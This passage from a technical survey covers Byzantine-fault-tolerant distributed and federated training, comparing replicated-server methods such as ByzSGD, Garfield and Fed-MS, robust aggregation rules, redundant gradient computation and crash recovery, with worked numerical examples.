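4. It checks whether the downloaded model is close enough to its prediction.
5. If the model fails either check, the worker tries the next server.

For the check in step 3, the worker calculates

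$$k=\frac{\lVert g_{t+1}-g_t\rVert}{\lVert \hat\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\rVert}$$

where $g_t$ is its old gradient, $g_{t+1}$ is the gradient from the downloaded model, $\theta_t$ is its old model and $\hat\theta_{t+1}$ is its prediction. It accepts the model if $k$ is no higher than most earlier values. With five servers and one possible fault, the cut-off is the 80th percentile.

A faulty server could pass this check with a carefully chosen model that is far from the correct ones, which is why the worker also measures the distance. The model passes if its distance from the prediction is less than

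$$\eta\lVert g\rVert\left(\frac{(3T+2)(n_w-f_w)}{4f_w}+2\big((t-1)\bmod T\big)\right)$$

where $\eta\lVert g\rVert$ is roughly the length of one training step. This is a loose limit. With 20 workers, of which five may be faulty, and $T=333$, it allows a distance of between 751 and 1,415 steps. If a step has length 0.01, a model can be at least 7.5 away from the prediction, so a bit flip that changes one parameter from 0.5 to 1.0 would easily pass. With $T=10$, the limit falls to between 24 and 42 steps.

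Undetected errors don't last indefinitely, because the workers download all the models every $T$ rounds and take the median. Exchanging models more often therefore tightens the distance check and shortens the time an error can last.

In the tests, the filters rejected correct models at a rate below 1% without an attack and below 3.5% under most attacks. When a faulty server reversed the signs in its model, the workers wasted up to 25% of their downloads. A rejection also uses some computing time, because the worker must compute a gradient before it can run the first check.

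The single download made training up to 70% faster than the basic version, with the largest gains for large models. It also reduced the required number of workers to $2f_w+1$, but the required number of servers remained $3f+2$.

### What ByzSGD cost in experiments

In 2020, El-Mhamdi and colleagues tested ByzSGD with up to 20 workers on image-recognition models of 80,000 to 63 million parameters. They compared it with ordinary TensorFlow, a widely used training library, running on a single trusted server.

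The often-quoted 32% overhead comes from one comparison on a small model. TensorFlow reached 60% accuracy in 268 seconds, and the slowest version of ByzSGD took about 32% longer. Across models of different sizes, the overhead per update was 24–176% with the single download and 28–220% without it. The top of the second range, where each update took 3.2 times as long, is a better guide for someone planning to train a larger model.

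ByzSGD's final accuracy was about 5% lower than TensorFlow's, even without faults. The researchers attribute this to the rule that discards some gradients. An operator who trusts the workers could keep the ordinary mean in step 4 and would probably avoid most of the drop in accuracy.

Another test gave one server each of four faults in turn. The server reversed the signs in its model, replaced the parameters with random numbers, set a random 10% of them to zero, or multiplied each one by 1.035. Training reached high accuracy in every case. The test with zeros is the most relevant to hardware faults, because zeros were common in the GPU simulations by Tung and colleagues.

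Longer intervals between exchanges saved time and, without an attack, made little difference to accuracy. When one server reversed its model, longer intervals made accuracy fluctuate more near the end of training. Exchanging models after every round gave the steadiest result but was the slowest. An operator could start with long intervals and shorten them as training nears its end, when there is less time to recover from an error.

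Not all of the tests met the proof's requirements. The proof requires eleven servers to tolerate three faulty ones, but one test used only ten, although none of them was actually faulty.

ByzSGD limits the damage from a faulty server without identifying it. With exact replication, any mismatch between hashes indicates a fault, but in ByzSGD even correct servers hold different models. To look for a faulty server, the operator can record how far each server's model is from the median at every exchange and investigate any server that is repeatedly the furthest away. At the end of training, taking a final median of all the models is safer than keeping one server's copy, which might be faulty.

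### Most of the cost is communication

Guerraoui, Guirguis and colleagues (2020), in *Garfield*, measured these costs more broadly. Garfield is a software library that adds protection against faulty servers and workers to TensorFlow and PyTorch, another training library. Its replicated servers exchange models after every round. The tests covered image models of up to 129 million parameters and compared three kinds of protection with ordinary training:

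| Protection | Extra time per update on CPUs | Extra time per update on GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| One trusted server, some faulty workers | 69–492% | 5–219% |
| Several servers, of which some may crash | 83–537% | 7–286% |
| Several servers, some faulty servers and workers | 88–544% | 14–292% |

Tolerating arbitrary server faults added only slightly more overhead than tolerating crashes. Both designs send every worker's gradient to several servers, and communication accounted for more than 75% of the overhead, while the robust aggregation rules accounted for less than 11%. However, the comparison understates the extra overhead of protecting against arbitrary faults, because an operator worried only about crashes could use one server and save checkpoints.

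Guerraoui and colleagues estimate that protecting against faulty servers as well as faulty workers adds up to 53% overhead compared with protecting against faulty workers alone. In a separate CPU test, tolerating one faulty server added 33% overhead. Tolerating more faulty servers slowed training further because it required more servers and therefore more messages.

The overhead grew with model size at first and then levelled off. Once a model is large, sending it takes most of the time in every design, and that time grows in proportion to the model's size. This suggests the percentages might hold for larger models, but 129 million parameters is still less than a thousandth the size of the largest language models.

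Protection also reduced accuracy by up to 10% when the team trained ResNet-50, an image model with 24 million parameters. Crash protection caused no such loss. Guerraoui and colleagues attribute the loss to the robust rules for gradients and, in some cases, to the differences between servers, but they don't separate the two effects.

In their tests with active faults, one of 11 workers and one of three servers sent either random numbers or correct values multiplied by −100. Ordinary training and the crash-tolerant system failed to learn anything useful, while the fully protected system trained normally.

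### Fed-MS leaves the comparison to the clients

ByzSGD sends every update to every server, which is difficult for clients with slow connections. *Fed-MS* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for federated learning with servers at the edge of a network, such as outdoor equipment that an attacker might reach. Each client trains for a few steps and then uploads its model to one randomly chosen server. Each server averages the models it receives and sends the result to every client. The client then takes a trimmed mean, discarding the highest and lowest values for each parameter and averaging the rest.

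If up to $B$ of the $P$ servers may be faulty, the client discards the $B$ lowest and $B$ highest values it receives for each parameter and averages the rest. For example, if five servers, one of them faulty, send 0.49, 0.50, 0.52, 0.53 and 100, the client discards 0.49 and 100 and averages the other three, which gives about 0.517.

The servers never exchange models. They don't need to, because each one computes a new average from the clients' models every round, so an error in one average doesn't carry over to the next within the server. This would change if the servers used momentum, because each would keep its own record of past updates.

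The faulty servers must be a strict minority. Discarding the $B$ largest and $B$ smallest values leaves $P-2B$ to average, so nothing is left if exactly half the servers are faulty. No other rule could solve this problem, because if five servers send 0.5 and five send 0.9, a client cannot tell which group is correct.

The method also becomes less accurate as the number of faulty servers approaches half. Qi and colleagues show that the error from faulty servers is at most proportional to

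$$\frac{4P}{(P-2B)^2}$$

With ten servers, this factor is 1.1 if two are faulty and 10 if four are faulty.

### Why correct servers disagree in Fed-MS

Because uploads are random, each server averages a different group of clients. Suppose four clients have the values 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. A server that receives the first two computes 0.45, and a server that receives the last two computes 0.65. Both servers have computed correctly, although the mean of all four values is 0.55.

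In the experiments, 50 clients shared ten servers, so each server received five models on average. If a parameter's standard deviation across the clients is 0.10, the standard deviation of an average of five is about 0.045. An error of roughly that size from a faulty server can go unnoticed among the correct averages. Sending every model to every server would remove the differences between correct averages but take ten times as much upload traffic.

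Random uploads also waste some of the clients' work. If two of the ten servers are faulty, about a fifth of the clients send their models to a faulty one each round. The clients choose again every round, so no client's data stay excluded for long.

A server may receive nothing in a round. With 50 clients and ten servers, the chance of this is $0.9^{50}$, or 0.5%, for any one server, so it happens to at least one of them in about one round in 20. The averaging formula would then divide by zero. An operator needs a rule for this case, such as having the server announce that it has no result and letting the clients trim the remaining models.

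### How well Fed-MS worked

Qi and colleagues simulated 50 clients training an image model on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Two of the ten servers were faulty, in one of four ways:

- They added random noise to their averages.
- They sent random numbers between −10 and 10.
- They partly reversed the latest change to the model.
- They sent the average from two rounds earlier.

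The last of these could also happen by accident, for example if a server restarted from an old copy.

The paper's main claim is that Fed-MS raised accuracy from 10%, no better than guessing, to about 70–76%. The stated range varies slightly within the paper, and the detailed results for the four attacks are 73–76%. The undefended system sometimes did better than 10%. With added noise, its accuracy was 48% when one server in ten was faulty and 25% when three in ten were.

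Without any faulty servers, Fed-MS and ordinary federated learning both reached about 75% accuracy. The trimmed mean therefore seems to lower accuracy only slightly when the clients are honest. This supports the view that most of the accuracy loss in ByzSGD and Garfield comes from filtering the workers' gradients, but only indirectly, because the three studies trained different models.

Clients must not underestimate the number of faulty servers. When two servers were faulty but clients discarded only one value at each end, accuracy stayed below 20% under two of the attacks. Overestimating the number is safer, but clients then discard more of the correct models.

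Fed-MS reached about 70% accuracy when the clients' data differed most, eight percentage points less than when the data were nearly identical. This moderate loss is more encouraging for federated learning than ByzSGD's assumption of identical distributions. However, the proof for Fed-MS requires a bowl-shaped error function with a single lowest point, which neural networks don't have.

Fed-MS assumes that every client is honest. A client that uploads a corrupted model spoils one server's average, so a few such clients could spoil more servers than the trimmed mean allows for. With ten servers and a limit of two faulty ones, three bad clients could exceed the limit by uploading to three different servers. *Blockchain assisted privacy preserving and robust federated learning* describes a defence against both malicious clients and malicious servers that reduces uploads in a similar way. It first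 compares the directions of the updates, then uses an algorithm that estimates which sources are reliable.

In Boitier and colleagues' system, the clients also guard against faulty servers. After the servers vote, each client downloads several of the approved models and combines them with a robust rule. This protects the client from a faulty server that sends a different model from the one it voted for.

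### Traffic for 100 clients and a 2 GB model

For the example from the section on voting, with 100 clients, a 2 GB model and at most one faulty server, the methods need the following traffic per round:

| Method | Servers | Uploads | Between servers | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One server, no protection | 1 | 200 GB | 0 | 200 GB |
| Exact replication with forwarding | 3 | 200 GB | 400 GB | 200 GB |
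| ByzSGD, all models downloaded | 5 | 1,000 GB | 40 GB every $T$ rounds | 1,000 GB |
| ByzSGD, one model downloaded | 5 | 1,000 GB | 40 GB every $T$ rounds | 200 GB |
| Fed-MS | 3 | 200 GB | 0 | 600 GB |

ByzSGD avoids consensus but uses more bandwidth than exact replication. No server has to wait for the others to agree, so ByzSGD makes most sense where messages are slow and bandwidth is plentiful. Its servers could forward gradients to one another to relieve the workers' connections, but the total traffic would remain the same.

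Fed-MS and exact replication both move 800 GB per round, but exact replication sends the extra data between servers, while Fed-MS sends it to the clients. On a 100 Mbit/s connection, a Fed-MS client needs eight minutes to download three models. With the ten servers used in the experiments, it would need almost 27 minutes. The client can save memory by downloading the same small block of parameters from every server and taking the trimmed mean before moving on to the next block.

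### Newer work and larger models

The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the models, may not work as a substitute for ByzSGD's median. *Approximate Agreement Algorithms for Byzantine Collaborative Learning* (2025) proves that machines that repeatedly exchange values and take the geometric median may never come together. An operator should therefore not replace ByzSGD's rule with another robust rule just because that rule combines updates well on a single server.

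Some newer multi-server methods keep the servers' models close but do not protect against wrong results. In *Distributed Federated Learning by Alternating Periods of Training*, Bhattacharyya and Kalaimani (2026) give each region its own server and clients, such as hospitals that can't send data abroad. After each period of training, neighbouring servers repeatedly average their models. If four servers form a ring and each gives equal weight to itself and its two neighbours, every exchange cuts their disagreement to a third of its previous size. The method doesn't rely on one central server, but a huge wrong value on one server would reach its neighbours in the first exchange and the remaining server in the second.

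Loosely synchronised copies have also become a practical way to train large language models, mainly because they save bandwidth. *Agora* (2026) describes training over the internet in which each copy of the model takes its own steps. The system occasionally averages a small, fixed fraction of the parameters while training continues, much as the syncer in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* merges copies one fragment at a time. These systems are good evidence that large models can tolerate small differences between copies, but weaker evidence for ByzSGD, because averaging lets one corrupted copy affect the others. A natural next experiment would be to take the median of each fragment, which would require much less traffic per exchange than sending whole models.

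Large models raise another problem because they often don't fit on one machine. In pipeline parallelism, each machine holds a few layers and passes its intermediate results to the next. *Go With The Flow* (September 2025) described research on training language models this way with Byzantine machines as "non-existent", and its method handles only crashes. *SENTINEL* (2026) has since proposed checks for the intermediate results. It points out that robust aggregation compares gradients from complete copies of the model, so it doesn't cover errors that pass between the layers of one copy. An operator who replicates the aggregator for such a model would also need a check at each handover between machines.

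## Filtering corrupted updates before they are combined

Servers that all work correctly will still agree on a bad model if a client sends them a bad update. Suppose five clients with equal weights send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 100 for some parameter. The mean is 20.84, which is far from what the four working clients sent. The median is 1.1, and so is the trimmed mean, which here drops the highest and lowest values and averages the other three.

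Giving the clients different weights doesn't solve the problem unless the server already knows which client is faulty. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* proves that one faulty client can move any average with fixed, non-zero weights to any value. In the example, the four correct updates add up to 4.2, so a fifth update of −19.2 would make the mean −3. The server needs a robust aggregation rule, which limits how far a faulty minority can move the result.

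### Four rules and their computing costs

The coordinate-wise median, which ByzSGD applies to the servers' models, takes the median of each parameter separately. With at least $2f+1$ clients, of which $f$ may be faulty, the median stays within the range of the correct values. Its computing time grows on average in proportion to $nd$, for $n$ clients and $d$ parameters, as it does for the mean (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2018, *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD*).

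The trimmed mean, familiar from Fed-MS, discards the $f$ highest and $f$ lowest values of each parameter before averaging. It also needs $2f+1$ clients.

Krum, which *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* introduced in 2017, picks one client's whole update. For each update, the server finds the $n-f-2$ others closest to it and adds up the squared distances. The update with the lowest total becomes the result. With five clients and $f=1$, each update has two neighbours to count:

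| Update | Two nearest updates | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.0, 1.1 | 0.05 |
| 1.0 | 0.9, 1.1 | 0.02 |
| 1.1 | 1.0, 1.2 | 0.02 |
| 1.2 | 1.1, 1.0 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 1.2, 1.1 | about 19,543 |

Krum breaks the tie in favour of the client that comes first in the list, so the result is 1.0. It counts only the nearest updates because two faulty clients could defeat a rule that counted all of them. If one sent 100 and the other sent 20.84, the second value would have the smallest total squared distance to the rest, so that rule would select it.

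Krum needs at least $2f+3$ clients to tolerate $f$ corrupted ones. The server has to compare every pair of updates across all the model's parameters, which means computing 4,950 distances for 100 clients. Krum then keeps only one update and discards the rest. Multi-Krum discards fewer by averaging several of the lowest-scoring updates.

Minimum-diameter averaging examines every possible group of $n-f$ updates, finds the group whose two most distant members are closest together, and averages it. In the example, it keeps the four correct updates and returns their exact mean, 1.05. It needs only $2f+1$ clients, but the number of groups grows quickly, from 15,504 when leaving out five of 20 clients to about 17 trillion when leaving out ten of 100. A later variant in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning* (2023) searches the same groups and does more computation on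 each, proportional to $d^3$ in the worst case.

The extra computation does buy accuracy. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums*, calculated how far each rule's result can be from the mean of the correct updates. They express the limit as a multiple of the largest distance between any two correct updates. For 20 clients, of which five are faulty, and a model with many parameters, their formulas give the last column of this table:

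| Rule | Clients needed | Computing time grows with | Limit on the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | $2f+1$ | $nd$ | 5.2 |
| Trimmed mean | $2f+1$ | $nd$, or $nd\log n$ with full sorting | 2.6 |
| Krum (a variant that needs fewer clients) | $2f+1$ | $n^2 d$ | 2.2 |
| Minimum-diameter averaging | $2f+1$ | $n^2 d$, plus the search through all groups | 0.67 |

No rule of this kind can have a limit below 0.33 in this case. The median's limit is high because small errors in many parameters add up to a large distance, even though each parameter stays within the correct range. These limits describe the worst case, and an accidental fault will rarely do as much harm.

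Hardware faults that scatter bit flips across many clients are a reason to prefer the coordinate-wise median or the trimmed mean, which treat each parameter separately, over rules that pick one whole update. Suppose three clients should all send (1, 1, 1), but each has one corrupted value, so the server receives (90, 1, 1), (1, 90, 1) and (1, 1, 90). The coordinate-wise median is still (1, 1, 1), but any rule that picks one whole update must return one containing a 90. Xie and colleagues proved that Krum has this weakness in general.

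All four rules work better when the correct updates are close together. Farhadkhani and colleagues had each worker send a running average of its recent gradients (its momentum) instead of the latest gradient, which smooths out the noise from random samples of data. In their image-recognition tests, robust rules and momentum each failed against some attacks when used alone and worked best together.

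### When correct clients disagree

Averaging over time reduces random noise, but not lasting differences between the clients' data. Suppose five correct clients send 0, 0, 0, 10 and 10, perhaps because two of the hospitals treat a different group of patients. The mean is 4, but the median and Krum's choice are both 0, so those two hospitals have no influence on this parameter. If the pattern persists, the model never learns from what is different in their data. A trimmed mean with $f=1$ gives 3.33, which is closer to the mean.

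If five clients send 0, 0, 0, 10 and 10, and one of them may be faulty, the server can't determine the correct mean from the updates alone. It could be 2.5 (if one of the tens is wrong), 5 (if one of the zeros is wrong) or 4 (if all are right). *Centroid Approximation for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning* (Cambus, Melnyk and colleagues, 2025) evaluates aggregation rules against this unavoidable uncertainty. Here the midpoint of the possible means, 3.75, is off by at most 1.25, while the median may be off by 5. But the midpoint isn't safe either, because one faulty client can shift it as far as it can shift the mean. For the updates 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 100, it would be about 13.4.

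Differences in data also reduce the number of faulty clients that any method can tolerate. *Robust Distributed Learning* (2023) proves that the faulty share must be below

$$\frac{1}{2+B^2}$$

where $B$ measures how quickly the disagreement between clients' gradients grows as the average gradient grows. With $B=0$ this is the familiar limit of one half. With $B=1$ it falls to a third, and with $B=2$ to a sixth, or 16 clients in 100. Even below the limit some error remains. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) shows why with two training problems that have different solutions but give the server identical results after filtering. Whatever the server does next, it will be wrong about at least one of them.

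One common remedy is bucketing, in which the server averages small random groups of updates and then applies the robust rule to the averages. The averages differ less from one another than the individual updates do, but a faulty client corrupts the average of its whole group. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) notes that such preparatory steps add computing time and can lower the number of faults the rule tolerates.

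The plain mean is sometimes better than a filter. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2024) considers clients whose only fault is wrong labels on their training examples. Such a client still computes a real gradient, so its update can't be arbitrarily large. When the clients' data differ enough, the mean's error is of the lowest order any method can achieve. If an operator mainly expects labelling mistakes, adding a filter may do more harm than good.

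### When the server can recover the exact solution

Gupta and Vaidya (2020), in *Resilience in Collaborative Optimization*, worked out when a server can find exactly the model it would have found from the correct clients alone. Let $Q_i(x)$ be the error of model $x$ on client $i$'s data. Their theorem assumes that these functions are smooth and bowl-shaped, and that fewer than half the clients are faulty. Exact recovery despite $f$ faulty clients is then possible if and only if the clients have a property called $2f$-redundancy:

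$$\arg\min_x \sum_{i\in \hat S} Q_i(x)=\arg\min_x \sum_{i\in S} Q_i(x)$$

for every group $S$ of $n-f$ clients and every smaller group $\hat S$ within it that has at least $n-2f$ members. In words, the data of any $n-2f$ clients must already be enough to determine the best model.

Suppose the model is the straight line $y=2x+1$, and each of four clients holds one point on it: (0, 1), (1, 3), (2, 5) and (3, 7). With $f=1$, any $n-2f=2$ clients must be enough to determine the line, and two points are. If the last client reports (3, 20) by mistake, the server can look for a line through three of the four points. Any such line passes through at least two correct points, so it must be the right one.

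The property fails with three clients because one point doesn't determine a line. If the clients report (0, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 9), every pair gives a different line, so any of the three could be the faulty one.

Redundancy requires that anything learned from one client's data could also be worked out from the other clients' data. The data doesn't have to be identical, and the clients in the first example had different data. In a data centre, the operator can reasonably aim for redundancy by giving the workers overlapping data. In federated learning, a hospital with unusual patients is often valuable because nobody else has similar records, and then the requirement isn't met.

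Real data are also noisy. If the points were slightly off the line, each pair would give a slightly different answer and exact recovery would be impossible. *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization* (2021) starts from this problem. Gupta, Liu and Vaidya (2021) summarise the approximate version in *Redundancy in cost functions for Byzantine fault-tolerant federated learning*. If the best models for any two such groups lie within a distance $\epsilon$ of each other, a server can get within $2\epsilon$ of the right answer, and no method can guarantee an error below $\epsilon$. The result does not account for the noise from random sampling in ordinary training, which adds to the error.

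### Computing the same gradient more than once

In a data centre, the operator can create redundancy directly by having several workers compute the same gradient, as in *DRACO* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2018). In its simplest version, DRACO divides the workers into groups of $2f+1$, and all workers in a group process the same examples. The server takes a majority vote within each group and adds up the winning gradients. With 15 workers and $f=1$, there are five groups of three.

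Training with this filter produces the same model as training without faults, so the filter does not reduce accuracy. Chen and colleagues also proved that any scheme with this guarantee needs at least $2f+1$ copies of each gradient to tolerate $f$ faulty workers. Tolerating one faulty worker therefore triples the computing time, and tolerating five multiplies it by 11. The copies must also match bit for bit, so workers must perform operations in a fixed order, as servers must when they vote.

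Most of those copies are wasted when nothing is wrong. Gupta and Vaidya (2019), in *Randomized Reactive Redundancy for Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Parallelized Learning*, therefore request extra copies only after a mismatch:

1. In most rounds, each worker computes its own gradients as usual and the server averages them.
2. With probability $q$, the server checks the round by having $f+1$ workers compute each gradient. At least one of them is correct, so a wrong copy can't go unnoticed.
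3. If the copies differ, $f$ more workers compute the disputed gradient. The majority of the $2f+1$ copies identifies the faulty workers, and the server excludes them from later rounds.

The copies needn't use extra bandwidth. In one of their examples, three workers each compute two of the gradients $g_1$, $g_2$ and $g_3$ and send a single combination: $c_1=g_1+2g_2$, $c_2=g_3-g_2$ and $c_3=-g_1-2g_3$. The server can get the total from any two of these, as $c_1+c_2$, $-(c_2+c_3)$ or $(c_1-c_3)/2$. If the gradients are 1, 2 and 3, the workers send 5, 1 and −7, and all three calculations give 6. If the third worker sends −9 instead, the calculations give 6, 8 and 7, which reveals an error but not which worker made it. In floating-point arithmetic, the comparison would need a small tolerance, as a checksum does.

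The table shows how many gradients the workers compute for each one that the server uses, as long as no fault appears:

| Method | General | $f=1$ | $f=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | $1$ | 1 | 1 |
| DRACO | $2f+1$ | 3 | 11 |
| Reactive, every round checked | $f+1$ | 2 | 6 |
| Reactive, one round in ten checked | $1+qf$ | 1.1 | 1.5 |

Gupta and Vaidya give the last method's expected efficiency as at least $1-q\cdot 2f/(2f+1)$, which is 91% for $f=5$ and $q=0.1$. This figure understates the extra computation because it averages the efficiency of separate rounds. If one round in ten takes up to 11 times the work, the total work can double. Operators budgeting for hardware should use the total.

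Random checks also miss some errors. If a defective worker miscalculates in a share $p$ of the rounds, the chance that it is still unidentified after $t$ rounds is at most $(1-qp)^t$. With $p=0.01$ and $q=0.1$, it takes about 3,000 rounds to be 95% sure of finding it. Gupta and Vaidya argue that training will recover from the errors made in the meantime, because it converges from any starting point. They also suggest checking more often while the model's loss is high. Recovery is plausible after moderate errors but not after one that sets a parameter to 10³⁸, so the server should still reject extremely large values in every round.

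Federated learning usually rules out both methods, because the server can't give one client's data to another. To check a hospital's gradient, a second hospital would need the first one's patient records. A client can instead compute its own update twice, on two of its own machines. That would catch most hardware errors without moving any data, but it would miss errors caused by faulty scanners or wrong labels.

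### Comparing each client with itself

Prakash, Hashemi and colleagues (2020) proposed DiverseFL in *Secure and Fault Tolerant Decentralized Learning* to detect faults without mistaking unusual data for them. It gets around the privacy problem by having each client send only 1–3% of its data, before training, to an enclave, a protected area of the server's processor that the server's operator can't read. In every round, the enclave trains the current model on each client's sample and compares the resulting "guiding update" with the update that client sent. It never compares clients with one another.

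An update passes if it points in roughly the same direction as the guiding update and is between half and twice as long. The directions count as roughly the same if the sum of the products of the two updates' coordinates is positive. If the guiding update is (3, 4), with length 5, a client's update of (2, 5) passes. The reversed update (−2, −5) fails the direction test, and (200, 500) fails the length test. An error that turns (2, 5) into (4, 5) would pass, so the method limits the damage from small errors without removing it.

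In an experiment with 23 clients, five of which had wrong labels, the working clients that Prakash and colleagues plotted passed the direction test in all 1,000 rounds, while three faulty ones passed in only one to three rounds. On CIFAR-10, with five clients sending random numbers, DiverseFL reached 80.8% accuracy, compared with 81.0% for a server that knew exactly which clients were faulty.

DiverseFL also works when most clients are faulty, which no median can do. With 17 of 23 clients faulty, it reached 28.5% accuracy, the same as a server told in advance which clients were faulty. Accuracy was low in both cases because each client held only one or two kinds of picture, so the six working clients didn't have enough data to train a good model.

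The extra computation is modest. With 3% samples, one enclave could serve between 38 and 105 clients without slowing training, depending on the model. But the clients in this test were very slow Raspberry Pi 3 computers, so an enclave would keep up with far fewer modern machines.

DiverseFL assumes that each client was free of faults when it sent its sample. If a hospital's scanner was already miscalibrated, the sample contains the same error as the rest of the data, so the update computed from the sample matches the client's own update and the fault goes undetected. A malicious client could create this situation deliberately. The method also requires some raw data to leave the client, which may be unacceptable even if only an enclave can read it.

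### Results from 2025 and 2026

Most tests of robust rules have used dozens of simulated clients of equal size. In *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, Malkani (2026) instead used real medical data from groups of four to six hospitals or regions, in 54,214 training runs. Several rules are unusable or redundant with so few clients. Krum can't tolerate one faulty hospital out of four. Bulyan, which combines Krum with a trimmed mean, needs $4f+3$ clients, or seven for a single fault, which is more than any of these groups has. With four hospitals and $f=1$, the trimmed mean averages the middle two values, so it is the same as the median.

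Differences in the size of clients' datasets caused the worst failures. Federated averaging gives clients with more data more weight, and some systems do the same with the median. In a set of skin images from six centres, one centre held 53.4% of the training data. A weighted median equals the value sent by any client with more than half the weight, so this centre alone determined the model. A fault that inflates a client's reported number of examples would have the same effect.

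When a large hospital becomes faulty, accuracy falls partly because its good data are missing, which no filter can prevent. Other tests mix this loss with the loss caused by the faulty updates themselves. Malkani also separated the two, by training the model again without that hospital. The table shows accuracy on the skin images, averaged over several types of fault. It includes centered clipping, which pulls any update too far from a reference point back to a fixed distance from it and then averages the updates.

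| Rule | No faults | Largest centre absent | Largest centre faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted mean | 54.8% | 38.9% | 21.3% |
| Weighted median | 48.9% | 37.5% | 12.4% |
| Unweighted median | 44.3% | 36.8% | 33.0% |
| Unweighted centered clipping | 49.4% | 39.0% | 36.1% |
| Multi-Krum, weighted after selection | 52.7% | 35.2% | 33.5% |

The weighted median did worse than no defence. The unweighted median protected the model reasonably well, but when every centre was healthy it scored more than ten percentage points lower than the weighted mean. Multi-Krum, which chose updates without regard to size and then weighted them, scored only two points lower. Krum reached only 23.2% without faults because it discards all but one update in each round.

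Filtering helped less on the heart disease data, which came from four hospitals. With one faulty hospital, the unweighted robust rules averaged between 64.1% and 65.0% accuracy, little or no better than the unweighted mean's 64.3%. Weighted rules did somewhat better there because no hospital held more than half the data. In one test, the faulty hospital sent values just one standard deviation from the average of the others. The median then lowered accuracy at the worst-served hospital by 9.5 points, while the plain mean barely lowered it.

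Malkani recommends unweighted centered clipping as the best overall compromise, but he tested it on very simple models with only one faulty client in six, which is a mild test. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2025) simulated 200 clients, up to 40% of them malicious, and training with centered clipping diverged under some of their attacks. The two results conflict less than they seem to because, according to Farhadkhani and colleagues, the proof for centered clipping covers only about one faulty client in ten, and the method needs a good estimate of the gradient noise.

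Parsa and colleagues' own method, FedLAW, learns during training how much weight to give each client's update. The server sends out a trial model, and each client returns its loss and gradient for that model. The server then gives more weight to clients whose updates reduce the overall loss, limits the weight of any one client, and sets the weights of the least helpful clients to zero. With wrong labels on 40% of the clients, FedLAW reached 70.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 62.2% for Bulyan, the next best. Bulyan's guarantee covers at most 49 faulty clients out of 200, and this test had 80, so a rule may still work well with more faulty clients than its guarantee covers. FedLAW's main drawback is that each round requires two exchanges with every client, although the team found that it needed fewer rounds.

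Clients that fine-tune a language model often train only small added matrices, called LoRA adapters, and send those to the aggregator. *Safe-FedLLM* (2026) reports that traditional statistical filters fail on these updates, so a rule tested on small image models may not protect a language model. The paper proposes a classifier trained to recognise malicious updates. This classifier doesn't transfer well between models, requires all clients to start from the same random seed, and may become less reliable as training changes the updates.

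Because the results depend heavily on the data, an operator should test several rules on data like their own. *ByzFL* (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025) is a free software library that includes the common rules, simulated attacks and ways to vary the differences between clients. The test should include runs without faults, runs with each large client removed in turn, and separate results for each client, since an average can hide poor results at a hospital whose updates the filter has excluded.

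### A filter needs a correct server

Filtering updates does not protect clients from faults in the server that runs the filter. If a bit flips after filtering and changes the correct median from 1.1 to 0.55, every client receives 0.55. A server with a defective processor could also miscalculate Krum's scores and select an update it should have rejected.

The guarantees for these filtering rules assume that the server itself works correctly. Farhadkhani et al. and Gupta and Vaidya both specify a trusted server, and *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* mentions in a footnote that replication could remove the need for one. Filtering therefore has to be combined with checks on the server. Since a checksum can't verify a median or a choice between updates, the server must repeat the filtering or several servers must vote on the result.

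Krum needs particular care in such a vote because rounding can change which client it selects. In the first example, 1.0 and 1.1 have equal scores in exact arithmetic, so two healthy servers that round differently could choose different clients and end up 0.1 apart. With a mean, rounding would change only the last digits. The servers should calculate the distances in the same order and number format, and vote on the list of accepted clients before they compare models.

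## Restoring a correct model after a crash or a corrupted round

A crashed server usually leaves a correct model behind, so its replacement can continue from the latest saved copy. After silent corruption, the latest copy may contain the error, in which case the operator has to find one saved before the error occurred. Most recovery software handles only crashes.

### From the crash to the next round

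Recovering from a server crash takes four steps:

1. The other machines notice that the server has stopped, usually because its regular "heartbeat" messages no longer arrive.
2. They appoint a replacement.
3. The replacement loads the saved state.
4. It resumes or restarts the interrupted round and tells the clients where to send their updates.

Detecting the crash is the first step, and it can take the longest. In the tests by Aljbab and Barrak, the surviving workers in the six arrangements that halted took about ten minutes to detect a crash, because PyTorch by default waits 600 seconds for an unresponsive machine. With the limit set to 30 seconds in the ring arrangement, the surviving workers detected the crash after 30 seconds. The program has to set this limit when it creates the group of communicating processes. Changing the environment variable NCCL_TIMEOUT had no effect.

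If the limit is very short, a brief network failure can cause the other machines to replace a server that is still running. With a ten-second limit, for example, a 20-second failure is long enough. Once the connection returns, both servers send out models, which is called split brain. Systems usually prevent this by requiring a majority of the machines to approve each new server and by numbering the appointments. Clients then ignore any server whose number is lower than the highest they have seen. PyTorch's fault-tolerance library, torchft, also uses heartbeats and a quorum to prevent split brain.

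The simplest way to handle the interrupted round is to restart it from the last model. Clients that still have their updates can resend them, but the server must not count any update twice. *Federated Analytics in Practice* (Srinivas, Cormode and colleagues, 2024) describes a Meta system that collects statistics from phones, where each phone resends its report until the server acknowledges it. If a server crashes after adding an update but before acknowledging it, the same update will arrive again. With updates of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, counting the last one twice changes the mean from 0.5 to 0.525. The server should therefore record the client's identity and the round number with every update it adds.

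### What the server has to save

A replacement that has only the model can continue training, but it won't continue the same run. The full state includes:

- the model and the round number
- the optimiser's state, such as momentum or Adam's two running averages
- the position in the learning-rate schedule
- the state of the random-number generator that picks clients
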